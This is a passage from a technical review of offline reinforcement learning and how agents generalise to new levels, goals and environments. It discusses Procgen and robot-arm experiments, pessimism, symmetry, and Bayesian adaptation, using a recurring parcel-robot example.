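| Decision Transformer | 82 | 45 | 61 | 44 |
| BCQ | 66 | 45 | 60 | 43 |
| CQL | 69 | 50 | 60 | 45 |
| IQL | 78 | 52 | 58 | 41 |

Cloning has the highest average in every column. With expert data, it also has the best score on new levels in 12 of the 16 games. Its lead on the mixed data is more surprising, because a method that uses rewards should be able to give more weight to the better half of the recordings.

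On average, online PPO did better on new levels than all six offline methods. The comparison is uneven, though, because PPO trained for 25 million steps, while the offline agents learned from one million steps generated by its final policy and never saw the mistakes it had made and corrected during training.

Returns also differ widely between games, which the averages don't show. The next table gives returns after training on expert data, first on the training levels and then on the new levels.

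| Game | Cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL | IQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miner | 12.4 → 7.9 | 11.4 → 1.5 | 7.0 → 2.2 | 8.5 → 1.7 |
| Heist | 7.8 → 2.4 | 7.3 → 1.8 | 3.7 → 0.4 | 5.0 → 0.6 |
| Climber | 8.3 → 4.9 | 8.0 → 3.6 | 1.9 → 1.0 | 5.2 → 2.3 |
| Bossfight | 7.2 → 5.9 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 8.6 → 8.1 | 8.5 → 7.6 |
| Starpilot | 20.9 → 17.7 | 14.4 → 10.7 | 26.4 → 22.4 | 24.1 → 22.9 |

In the two shooting games, *bossfight* and *starpilot*, CQL and IQL beat behavioural cloning on new levels and score almost as well as they did on the training levels. In *heist*, a maze with locks and keys, they score far below the 3.15 that Keshari measured for random play.

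One possible reason is how an agent chooses its actions. On new *heist* levels, Keshari's online agents did about as well as random play when they sampled actions from their policy, but scored only 0.45 when they always took the most probable action. In *miner*, the same change lowered their score from 5.93 to 0.60. An agent that always takes its top choice may repeat the same failing moves forever, whereas some randomness eventually gets it past them. Methods like CQL normally take the action with the highest value, so some of their worst scores may come from this rule rather than from what they learned.

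### A single level for comparison

To rule out faulty implementations as the cause of the poor results for offline reinforcement learning, Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested the same methods on one level at a time, using 100,000 recorded trajectories. They did this for two levels of each game.

With expert data from the first level, most methods did about as well as PPO in most games. With mixed data, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning in most games. On the second level, it matched or beat cloning in 9 of the 16 games and was clearly better in four, including *heist*. The implementations can therefore use rewards to improve on mixed recordings, as earlier work had found.

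An agent can succeed in the control by memorising a route, so the control doesn't test generalisation. It does show that the trouble begins when the data come from many levels. With mixed data from 200 levels, CQL trails behavioural cloning by 19 percentage points even on the training levels.

Mediratta and colleagues also trained agents on one to ten million steps sampled from PPO's entire 25-million-step training run, including its weak early play. All six methods scored near or below zero on both training and new levels, on a scale where zero is roughly the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. Data quality alone can't easily explain this, because a behavioural cloning agent normally plays about as well as the average of what it copies, and much of the run came from a policy that had already improved.

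### More varied data or more data?

To study the effect of level variety, Mediratta and colleagues kept the dataset at a million expert steps but increased the number of levels from 200 to as many as 100,000. Returns on the training levels hardly changed, while returns on new levels rose substantially for every method.

In a second experiment, the dataset grew from one million to ten million steps but still came from the same 200 levels. Returns rose slightly on both training and new levels, and the generalisation gap stayed about the same. The original dataset already averaged 5,000 steps per level, so most of the extra data probably repeated familiar situations.

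This suggests that a week of logs from each of fifty buildings would prepare the parcel robot better for a new building than a year of logs from one.

Two details complicate the result on level variety. The researchers trained a new PPO agent to generate the data for each number of levels, so the agent had also practised on more levels and may have provided better behaviour to copy. A million steps across 100,000 levels is also only ten steps per level, less than a typical episode, so the 100,000-level dataset can't have included a complete episode from every level. A further test used ten episodes per level, so the dataset grew with the number of levels, and showed a similar but weaker trend between 200 and 1,000 levels.

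### New shopping instructions

On WebShop, Mediratta and colleagues compared only behavioural cloning, CQL and BCQ. They left out the transformers because the pages were too long for them, and IQL because it would have needed changes to handle available actions that differ from page to page. The agents learned from human demonstrations. A separate, pretrained model generated the search query, so the agents only had to choose among links and options.

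A purchase can earn partial credit, so the researchers measured both the average score and the share of purchases that were exactly right. Cloning had the highest average score on both training and new instructions. BCQ got slightly more purchases exactly right on the training instructions, perhaps because it bought only when its confidence was high, but cloning got the most exactly right on new instructions.

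The researchers then collected up to 10,000 episodes from an existing imitation policy. On new instructions, this policy scores 59.9 out of 100 on average and makes a perfect purchase 29.1% of the time. All three methods improved greatly up to about 500 episodes and only slightly after that, and cloning stayed ahead. Larger datasets also contained more instructions, so this experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of size. The new instructions also didn't involve entirely new product categories, which would be a harder test.

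### Is this memorisation?

An agent that has memorised its training levels has learned which actions work in each of them, but not a rule that works in other levels. It would achieve high returns on the training levels and returns close to those of random play on new ones.

In *miner*, the Decision Transformer's return falls from 11.4 on training levels to 1.5 on new ones, close to the score of about 1.2 from random play. Across all the games, the two transformers trained on expert data keep only 54–57% of their training return on new levels, compared with 69% for behavioural cloning, 68% for BCQ, 67% for IQL and 73% for CQL.

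CQL, BCQ and IQL keep about the same share of their training return on new levels as cloning does, but their training return is lower, so memorisation doesn't explain why they trail cloning. On the mixed data, the gap between training and new levels is similar for all six methods, at 15 to 22 percentage points in the first table. Mediratta and colleagues therefore say that existing algorithms usually underfit in such settings, meaning that they haven't fully learned the training levels.

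Many of the algorithms began to overfit within 10 to 20 passes through the data, so the researchers stopped training when the return on the 50 validation levels had not improved for ten passes. The published gaps were measured after this early stopping, so they leave out some memorisation. On WebShop, longer training greatly improved performance on the training instructions but made it worse on new ones, which is strong evidence of overfitting. A company that has only logs couldn't use validation returns to decide when to stop.

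The result for variety fits memorisation too, since 200 levels are easier to memorise than 10,000. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that more levels contain more of the situations found in a new level. A more direct test would change only the background of a training level. The agent should still play well if it has learned the game, but fail if it recognises the level by its appearance.

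### Grouping situations by what happens next

Mazoure, Kostrikov and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions*, tried to make agents less dependent on appearance when levels look different but share the same rules. Their method trains the network to represent two images similarly if similar things happen afterwards, even if the images come from different levels.

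To measure what happens next, they use a generalised value function. It works like an ordinary value function but can add up any signal $c$, such as rewards or how often the agent takes a certain action:

$$G(o_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, c(o_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) \,\middle|\, o_t\right]$$

Here $o_t$ is the image that the agent sees at step $t$. The method then works in three steps:

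1. It estimates $G$ separately for each training level.
2. It ranks the images within each level by $G$ and divides them into seven groups of equal size.
3. Alongside the usual CQL training, it trains the network to give images in the same group similar features, whichever level they come from.

Ranking avoids comparing raw values, which can have very different scales. Suppose the parcel robot works in a small building and a large one, and the signal is the reward. Most values in the large building will be lower because its routes are longer, but the top seventh in each building will still mostly be situations close to the hand-over. The network should then learn what these situations have in common, regardless of door colour. The ranks can be misleading if the recorded behaviour differs too much between buildings. If the logged runs in the large building rarely got near the mailroom, its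 top seventh would include situations that are still far away.

Mazoure and colleagues built their own dataset for the 16 Procgen games, with five million steps from 200 levels of each game. With rewards as the signal, their method scored higher than plain CQL on new levels in 11 of the games. The median improvement was 12%, and the average was 26%, raised by a 189% improvement on *climber*. Two earlier methods that group images by similar actions averaged 7% and 48% below CQL. Mazoure and colleagues point out that nearly identical situations in two levels can have several equally good routes, so the recorded actions may differ.

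On this dataset, cloning scored 6% below CQL on average and beat it in only six games. In *heist*, it scored 64% below CQL, whereas in Mediratta and colleagues' experiments it scored more than five times as high as CQL. Mazoure and colleagues added some random actions to their recordings to stop CQL's values from collapsing, and they trained all their agents on randomly cropped images. Either choice could have changed the ranking. Cloning therefore does not always lead on new levels, even within Procgen.

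### Reaching goals that the data do not contain

An agent can also face a new goal in a familiar environment. Suppose the robot's logs contain deliveries only to rooms on the east side of the building, and the company now wants a parcel taken to the west side. The building works as before, but the robot is now rewarded for reaching a different room. A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ takes the goal $g$ as an extra input.

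*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduces GOAT, a method for reaching goals not seen in training. GOAT first relabels the data, replacing the original goals with places that the robot reached later in the same run. For example, a run that was meant for the mailroom but ended at reception still shows how to reach reception.

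It then imitates the relabelled actions, giving each one the weight

$$w = u(s,g)\, e^{\beta A(s,a,g)}\, \mathbb{1}[A(s,a,g) \ge c]$$

The middle factor is the same kind of advantage weight that IQL uses, but computed for a particular goal. The last factor discards actions whose advantage is below a threshold $c$. The factor $u$ is larger where the estimates of several Q-functions differ more, which tends to happen for state-goal pairs that are rare in the data. GOAT thus gives more weight to unfamiliar goals while still imitating only recorded actions.

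Yang and colleagues motivate this design with a bound on how far the policy falls short of an expert $\pi_E$ on a test distribution $T$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\hat{\varepsilon}_S(\hat{\pi}_E,\pi) + \varepsilon_S(\hat{\pi}_E,\pi_E) + d_1(T,S) + \sqrt{\frac{\log 2|\Pi| + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}\right]$$

The first two terms are the error in imitating the weighted data and the difference between the weighted data and a true expert. The third is the distance between the training distribution $S$ and the test distribution, both over combinations of states and goals. The last term shrinks as the number of samples $m$ grows. Yang and colleagues prove that weighting all combinations equally minimises the third term in the worst case, which is the reason for the factor $u$.

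However, weights can only change the balance among combinations already in the data. If every test goal is new, $d_1$ has its maximum value of 2 whatever the weights are. The theorem therefore can't explain success on the west side of the building. That success depends on how the network generalises, and on the assumption that the right action for a given state and goal is the same in training and testing.

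Yang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms and hands that reach for, push, slide or pick up objects. In one dataset, all the objects and goals were on the right side of a table, but the test also included the left side. The results table gives average success rates as percentages.

| Method | Familiar goals (9 tasks) | Unseen goals (17 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | 60 | 22 |
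| Cloning with relabelling | 62 | 29 |
| CQL with relabelling | 69 | 47 |
| WGCSL, an earlier weighted imitation method | 88 | 62 |
| GOAT | 90 | 68 |
| GOAT with an expectile loss for its values | 91 | 71 |

Cloning performs best on Procgen but worst here. The data came from an online agent's exploration, so it included many poor actions for cloning to copy. When Yang and colleagues added the components one at a time, relabelling raised cloning's success on unseen goals by 7 points, and weighting by advantage added another 24. The factor $u$, the part aimed specifically at unfamiliar goals, added 4.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing better actions to imitate, which also helps with familiar goals.

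Yang and colleagues suggest that pessimism limits CQL's performance on unseen goals. In a simpler test, where a point moves around a plane, CQL trained on clean expert data stayed in the half of the plane that the data covered. But in the robot tasks, CQL's score drops by 22 points from familiar to unseen goals, about the same as GOAT's and less than WGCSL's drop of 26. CQL's lower score on unseen goals mostly reflects a lower score on familiar ones, as with the Procgen levels.

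### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have used different datasets and tasks, so their scores can't be used to update the ranking of the six methods that Mediratta and colleagues compared. The closest successor, *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), used recordings from seven Procgen games to train agents, then tested them on new levels. Its method first trains a world model to predict the next image from the last four images and actions. The agent then practises inside this model instead of learning directly from the recordings.

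Each practice episode starts from a recorded image and runs for a random number of steps. Half of the time, the method reuses starting points where the agent recently did better than its value function had predicted, since the agent is likely to learn more from these. Güzel and colleagues report significantly better performance on new levels than leading offline methods. The agent can try actions that nobody recorded, but the model has to predict what happens next, and practice only helps where those predictions are accurate enough.

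In *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026) divide the policy into a higher level that chooses a short-term aim and a lower level that carries it out. The aims are relative to the agent, such as "go to the corner directly ahead" rather than "go to corner A", so experience from one corner can help at another. The method groups aims that require similar actions, because two corners may be equally far from the goal, and so have the same value, yet require turns in opposite directions. Mazoure and colleagues make the opposite choice, but for a different purpose. Wibault and colleagues report that their method outperforms single-level policies and earlier two-level ones on complex movement tasks.

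Other research tests agents on new reward functions, not only new goals. The agent trains without knowing its future task and must then maximise whatever reward function it receives. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) points out that ordinary offline methods can't do this because they train for a single task. Behaviour foundation models, which learn policies for a whole family of reward functions, have performed best so far.

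These models usually train on randomly generated reward functions. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) instead derived the training rewards from the recorded behaviour, and performance on new reward functions improved by an average of 20% across several benchmarks. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also tests agents trained on only 100,000 recorded steps, which cover little of the environment. In all these tests, only the reward changes and the environment stays the same, as if the parcel robot were given a new kind of errand in the same building.

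## Does caution about unseen actions cause failure in new environments?

On new Procgen levels, CQL and IQL usually did worse than behavioural cloning. Both methods guard against unseen actions, and this caution may explain the gap, but the comparison alone does not establish that.

Many researchers already think that pessimism harms generalisation. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MCQ, argues that conservatism should be "as mild as possible". It argues that a penalty like CQL's makes the value function drop sharply at the edge of the data, which makes it harder to learn a better policy. Mao and colleagues similarly criticise in-sample learning when the data lack the best actions.

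The evidence for this view comes from agents acting in the same environment that produced their data. Lyu and colleagues also report better "generalisation" from offline to online learning, but their agent continued training in the same environment.

The Procgen results don't support the view that caution about unseen actions causes failure in new environments very well either. If this caution were the main obstacle, behavioural cloning should also have done badly, because it stays even closer to the recorded actions than CQL or IQL.

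### A robot arm on a circle

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value only needs its estimates to rank the actions correctly. Suppose walking pace has a true value of 0.9 and full speed has a true value of 0. If the value function instead gives full speed −10, it is much too pessimistic, but the agent still chooses walking pace. In a new environment, the agent will choose correctly as long as the network still gives the right action the highest value.

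Weltevrede and colleagues studied this question with a simulated robot arm whose shoulder sits at some point on a circle. The arm has to bring its hand to the centre by applying torque at the shoulder and elbow. The shoulder's position is the context. The agent trains with the shoulder at four positions, 90° apart, and then has to do the task from any position on the circle.

Turning the whole scene changes the network's inputs but not the right torques. The problem therefore has a symmetry, a set of transformations that leave the optimal values unchanged. If $G$ is the set of all rotations and $gs$ is the state $s$ after rotation $g$, then

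$$Q^{*}(gs, a) = Q^{*}(s, a) \quad \text{for every rotation } g \text{ in } G \text{ and every action } a$$

From the training positions, the agent sees only the four rotations in a smaller set $B$. To generalise, it has to treat all the other rotations in the same way. For the parcel robot, repainting every door would be a transformation of this kind, as long as colour is unrelated to where the mailroom is.

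### When very strong pessimism does no harm

To isolate the effect of pessimism, Weltevrede and colleagues removed the rest of offline learning from the problem. They took the states that an optimal policy visits in the training environments, assigned pessimistic values $\hat{Q}$ to the actions there, and trained a network $q_\theta$ to reproduce these values:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s} \big\| q_\theta(s) - \hat{Q}(s) \big\|^2$$

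This procedure, called distillation, does not bootstrap or search for overrated actions. The level of pessimism $\eta$ is the largest amount by which any target falls below the true value.

Their first theorem concerns targets that are the same at all four training positions. It requires the best action's target to exceed those of all worse actions by a sufficient margin. The policy is then optimal in the test environments with high probability, however large $\eta$ is. The proof has three steps:

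1. Imagine averaging infinitely many networks, each infinitely wide and trained from different starting weights. Gerken and Kessel proved in 2024 that this average gives exactly the same output at all four training positions.
2. At any other position, the average can differ from its output at the nearest training position only by a limited amount, which depends on how far apart the two are. With four positions, the arm is never more than 45° from one of them.
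3. With high probability, a single very wide network stays within a fixed distance of the average.

Suppose the two distances add up to at most 0.1. At a new position, an action with a target of 0.9 then has a value of at least 0.8, and one with a target of 0.6 has a value of at most 0.7, so the first action still ranks higher. If the second target were 0.75, the order could change. To guarantee the same order, the gap between the targets must be more than twice the possible error.

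The proof as written covers only targets no larger in absolute size than the true values, although the theorem appears to cover pessimism of any strength. The limit in the proof's second step grows with the absolute size of the targets. Weltevrede and colleagues replace this size with that of the true values, reasoning that pessimistic values are lower. But a lower value can be larger in absolute size, as when a true value of 1 falls by 10 to −9.

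The conclusion may still hold more widely. Subtracting a large constant from the target for every wrong action makes the margin between right and wrong actions grow along with the possible error. The targets then mostly indicate which action is right, much like the labels in behavioural cloning.

### When milder pessimism fails

According to the second theorem, an asymmetric value function can generalise worse than a far more pessimistic symmetric one, even if both lead to optimal behaviour in training. One example is enough to prove this, and Weltevrede and colleagues use a very simple one.

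An agent starts somewhere on a circle and has three actions. The first ends the episode with a reward of 1. The other two do nothing, so the agent can still take the first action afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the actions' true values are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 at every position. The table shows asymmetric targets with $\eta = 1$, and the values at 45° if the pattern of these targets continues smoothly between the training positions.

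| Position | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° (training) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° (training) | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180° (training) | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270° (training) | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 45° (new) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.11 |

In training, the first action always has the highest value and no action's value is overestimated. Plotted against each other, the values of the other two actions at the four training positions form the corners of a square. A smooth network may follow the circle through these corners instead of the straight sides. Halfway between 0° and 90°, the third action's estimated value then reaches $0.9 + 0.21\eta$, which is more than the agent could ever earn. The agent chooses this useless action, stays in the same state, and repeats the choice forever.

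The theorem shows that comparing two amounts of pessimism is not enough to predict which agent will generalise better. It doesn't show that every small asymmetry is harmful, because the failure here requires $\eta$ to exceed about 0.48 plus an allowance for the network's errors.

Logs could easily produce this kind of asymmetry. Suppose two floors of the parcel robot's building have identical lifts, but drivers sometimes reversed out of the lift on the first floor and never did on the second. CQL would lower the value of reversing much more on the second floor than on the first, although the action is equally good on both. The drivers' habits would then determine how much CQL lowers the value of each action, and a network might extend that pattern to new floors.

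### What happened as pessimism increased

Weltevrede and colleagues tested both theorems on the robot arm with ordinary networks of limited width. They allowed nine combinations of torques and treated the values an online agent had learned as the true values. For the symmetric targets, they subtracted $\eta$ from the value of every action except the best. For the asymmetric targets, they subtracted only 0.01 from the value of every wrong action, then varied the values of two of them from one position to the next, as in the circle example. The table gives average returns over 50 runs, on a scale where the maximum is about 1.

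| Level of pessimism $\eta$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Symmetric, new positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetric, new positions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The symmetric results show that strong pessimism does not always prevent generalisation. The arm still works almost perfectly at new positions even though the values are too low by ten times the maximum return.

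But the improvement from 0.76 to 0.99 isn't evidence that pessimism is good in itself, because subtracting a constant from the value of every wrong action also widens the margin, which the first theorem requires. A real offline algorithm can't identify which actions are wrong. If it also lowered the value of the best action because the data rarely contained it, the margin would shrink or disappear.

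The two kinds of targets are also hard to compare at the same $\eta$ because their margins differ. At $\eta = 1$, the symmetric targets have a margin of at least 1, while the asymmetric ones are guaranteed a margin of only 0.01. It is fairer to compare the asymmetric targets with their own starting point, which is identical to the symmetric one. From there, return at new positions falls modestly, from 0.76 to 0.68, while training return remains perfect.

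The much larger drop at $\eta = 10$ is mostly a failure to learn the training positions. Between $\eta = 1$ and $\eta = 10$, return falls by 0.49 at the training positions and by 0.45 at new ones, so the generalisation gap shrinks slightly. The network probably can't reproduce values of this size accurately enough to preserve such a small margin. Both theorems assume optimal behaviour in training, so they don't apply here.

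### Enforcing the symmetry

If uneven data produce uneven values, a designer who knows the symmetry can try to restore it, usually by data augmentation. This means also training on transformed copies of the data. For the arm, each copy pairs the same torques with a rotated scene.

Weltevrede and colleagues recommend a consistency loss instead. With IQL, they train the values normally and add a term to the policy extraction step:

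$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + c\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\; g \in B}\Big[\big\| f_\theta(s) - f_\theta(gs) \big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $L_{\text{imitation}}$ is IQL's usual weighted imitation loss, $f_\theta$ is the policy network's output, and $c$ sets the strength of the new term. The new term requires the same output in the original and the rotated scene, whether or not that output is a good action. Ordinary augmentation instead makes the network imitate the recorded action at each angle, even if that action was a mistake.

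All the training data came from a single shoulder position, and each dataset had only ten episodes. The expert data came from a trained agent, and the poor data came from the same agent acting at random 60% of the time. The mixed dataset was half expert data and half poor data. The methods could use the four 90° rotations. The tests used 100 other shoulder positions.

| Algorithm | Data | No augmentation | Augmented data | Consistency loss |
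| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IQL | Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| IQL | Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| IQL | Poor | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL | Expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL | Mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL | Poor | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With IQL on mixed data, all three versions had a perfect return at the training position, so the rise from 0.34 to 0.96 comes entirely from better generalisation. Ordinary augmentation produces about half of that rise.

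CQL has no separate policy to extract, so the consistency loss acts on the Q-function. It helps on expert data but hardly improves on ordinary augmentation for the other two datasets. The evidence for preferring the consistency loss to ordinary augmentation therefore comes mainly from IQL.

The effect also depends on where the symmetry is enforced. Applying the loss to the last hidden layer of IQL's policy gave only 0.67 on mixed data, because the output layer could still treat the rotated scenes differently. Applying either technique to IQL's value functions alone had almost no effect, because IQL uses its values only to weight recorded actions in recorded states, so its values at other angles don't affect the policy.

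This last result also limits what we can conclude about pessimism from the remedy. The theorems concern the symmetry of a value function used to choose actions directly, while the largest gains came from making a policy symmetric without changing its values. None of these comparisons varied how pessimistic the algorithm was, so they show that an agent can generalise well without becoming less cautious, but they don't measure how much harm its caution did.

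The experiments were also limited to one small task and two algorithms, and the researchers chose the strength of the loss partly by testing performance at additional held-out positions. A company with logs from only one building could not run such a test. The designer must also know in advance which symmetry holds. Requiring the parcel robot to mirror its steering in mirrored scenes would harm its performance if people always kept to the right in corridors. Two buildings with unrelated floor plans may have no useful symmetry.

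Güzel et al., in *Synthetic Data Is Sufficient for Zero-Shot Visual Generalization from Offline Data*, augment the recorded data and then use a generative model to produce more. This significantly reduced the generalisation gap on Procgen and on robot control from images, without any change to the offline algorithms. The algorithms kept whatever pessimism they had, so pessimism can't have been the only obstacle to generalisation.

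### Learning from environments with different rules

Symmetry is useful when environments differ only in ways that leave the right action unchanged. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments whose rewards and transitions may differ arbitrarily. Each training environment is a random draw from some distribution, and the dataset contains several recorded episodes from each. The agent can't see which environment it is in when it acts. The aim is the single policy with the highest average return over the whole distribution:

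$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[J_c(\pi)\big]$$

where $J_c(\pi)$ is the return in environment $c$. This policy can be worse than the best one for a particular building. For some families of environments, earlier work had proved that no agent can find the best policy for each without further experience there, even after training online.

Wang and colleagues first prove that merging the logs can be a serious mistake. Without labels for the environments, the merged data look exactly like data from one average environment. In this average, each environment counts for more on the actions that its own drivers took often. If $p(c)$ is the probability of environment $c$ and $\mu_c(s,a)$ is the frequency of a state and action in its logs, the average reward is

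$$\bar{r}(s,a) = \frac{\sum_c p(c)\, \mu_c(s,a)\, r_c(s,a)}{\sum_c p(c)\, \mu_c(s,a)}$$

Their example can be restated as a choice among three routes in two equally likely buildings. Drivers in building A nearly always went left and occasionally took the middle route. Drivers in building B always went right.

| Route | Reward in A | Reward in B | Average in the merged logs | True average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
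| Left | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that learns from the merged logs goes left or right and earns 0 on average, while the middle route would earn 0.5. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the drivers chose routes knowing which building they were in, so the logs don't show that each side route is bad in the other building. If the drivers had chosen routes at random in both buildings, the merged averages would have been correct.

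Wang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why offline reinforcement learning did worse than cloning on Procgen. The example doesn't support that, because a cloner would go left and right equally often and also earn 0. Procgen images also show a lot about the level, so Procgen's merged data are less ambiguous than these logs.

### Pessimism within each environment

Both algorithms that Wang and colleagues propose keep the environments separate. They estimate a policy's value in each environment cautiously, using the same kind of penalty as Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration.

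**Pessimistic empirical risk minimisation (PERM)** computes this cautious value for every candidate policy in each of the $n$ training environments. It then picks the policy with the highest average:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{V}_i^{\pi}$$

**Pessimistic proximal policy optimisation (PPPO)** goes through the environments one at a time, so it doesn't have to compare every policy in all of them at once. It starts with a policy that chooses actions at random. After each environment, it multiplies the probability of every action by $e^{\alpha \hat{Q}(s,a)}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With 100 environments and ten-step episodes, $\alpha$ is 0.01, so if one action's value $\hat{Q}$ is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by about 1% each time. At the end, PPPO returns one of the policies it produced, chosen at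 random.

The main theorem for PERM bounds how far its policy falls short of $\pi^*$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; 7\sqrt{\frac{2 \log(6N/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; 2\,\bar{U}$$

$N$ measures the size of the set of candidate policies. $\bar{U}$ is the expected total penalty along the path of $\pi^*$ in one episode, averaged over the training environments. The square-root term shrinks only as the number of environments grows, so more logs from the same buildings don't reduce it. This fits the Procgen finding that training on more levels improved performance on new ones, while more data from the same levels did little to narrow the generalisation gap.

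The size of $\bar{U}$ depends on how well each environment's logs cover the actions of $\pi^*$. PPPO's bound has the same two parts, but its square root depends on the number of actions and the episode length instead of $N$.

The coverage requirement matters in the three-route example. Nobody in building B took the middle route, so a cautious agent would give it the lowest possible value there, and labels alone wouldn't lead the agent to choose it. Suppose a tenth of the trips in each building used the middle route. With enough trips, an agent that kept the logs separate would value this route at about 0.5. It would value the side routes at no more than 0, since each has a reward of 1 in one building and the lowest possible value, −1, in the other. The side routes would still average 1 in the merged logs.

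Wang and colleagues conclude that pessimism can help generalisation rather than hinder it, but its role in the theorem is narrower. Pessimism keeps the agent from overrating actions within each training environment, and variety among those environments lets it generalise to new ones. The theorem shows that a cautious agent can generalise, but it doesn't show that a less cautious one would do worse.

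The bound is also far too loose to predict results in practice. Suppose a robot's total reward is at most 1 and $\log(6N/\delta)$ is 10. The square-root part is then about 2.2 with 200 environments, and it falls to 0.1 only with 98,000. Keeping a separate model for each of that many environments would be unrealistic, so Wang and colleagues also analyse a version that merges environments into groups. Merging adds an error that depends on how much it distorts the policies' average values.

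The paper contains no experiments. However, Wang (2025) reports that the approach significantly outperformed earlier offline methods on Procgen, in a doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making*. Because the approach both separates the environments and adds a penalty, a higher score alone wouldn't show which of the two was responsible.

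All these guarantees assume that the new environment comes from the same distribution as the training environments. Logs from fifty office buildings could support a guarantee for another office building, but not for a hospital.

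## Can an agent keep its uncertainty and resolve it after deployment?

In the three-route example, the robot earned only 0.5 per trip, by taking the middle route, because it had to use the same route in both buildings. A robot that remembers its trips can do better. If it goes left first, it earns 1 in building A and −1 in building B, so after one trip it knows which building it is in. It can then earn 1 on every later trip by going left in A or right in B. Its total over ten trips averages 9 across the two buildings, compared with 5 for the middle route.

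Pessimistic methods deal with uncertainty before deployment by avoiding actions whose outcomes the data leave uncertain. A Bayesian agent keeps several possible models of the environment and uses what it observes after deployment to decide between them.

### Ten steps with an untried action

Suppose the robot has ten steps and two actions. The logs show that one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Nobody has tried the other, which is equally likely to give 1 every time or 0 every time.

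| Policy | Return if the new action pays 1 | Return if it pays 0 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the known action | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always the new action | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Try the new action once, then decide | 10 | 4.5 | 7.25 |

An agent that maximises its worst case takes the known action every time, because its worst-case total is then 5, compared with 4.5 if it tries the new action. On average, trying the new action is much better, because the agent has nine steps left in which to use what it learns. Trying it would gain nothing if there were only one step, but over ten steps it gives a higher total on average as long as the chance of success is above 1 in 11.

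*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with 100 steps and random rewards. The dataset contained only one of the two actions, which gave a reward of 1 half the time. Agents with a strong penalty for uncertainty never tried the other action. Agents without the penalty tried it briefly, losing a little reward when it was worse and gaining a lot when it was better.

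### The epistemic POMDP

The robot in this example sees its whole state, but it doesn't know which of two MDPs it is in. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) calls this kind of problem an epistemic POMDP. In a POMDP, or partially observable MDP, the agent sees only part of the state. "Epistemic" means the rest is unknown because the agent lacks data.

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, apply the idea to offline learning. They start from a prior $P(\mathcal{M})$, which gives the probability of each possible environment before any data. The dataset turns it into a posterior, and the agent maximises its average return over that posterior:

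$$P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(\mathcal{M})\, P(\mathcal{D} \mid \mathcal{M}), \qquad J_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big]$$

This is the return the agent would expect if someone drew an environment from the posterior at the start of each episode without telling the agent which one. The best policy therefore depends on what has happened so far. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the policy needs only the current state and a belief, which is the probability the agent currently gives each environment. After each step, the agent multiplies each environment's probability by how likely that environment was to produce the observed result, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

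A policy without memory can be far worse. Suppose the robot starts in the middle of a corridor that runs 100 steps in each direction. The mailroom is at one end, but no logged run reached either end. A robot with memory walks to one end and, if necessary, back to the other. This takes 100 or 300 steps, so 200 on average. A robot that reacts only to its current position has no record of whether it has already checked the other end. If it always turns right, it may never arrive, so it has to turn at random. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such a robot needs at least about 5,000 steps on average, however cautious it is.

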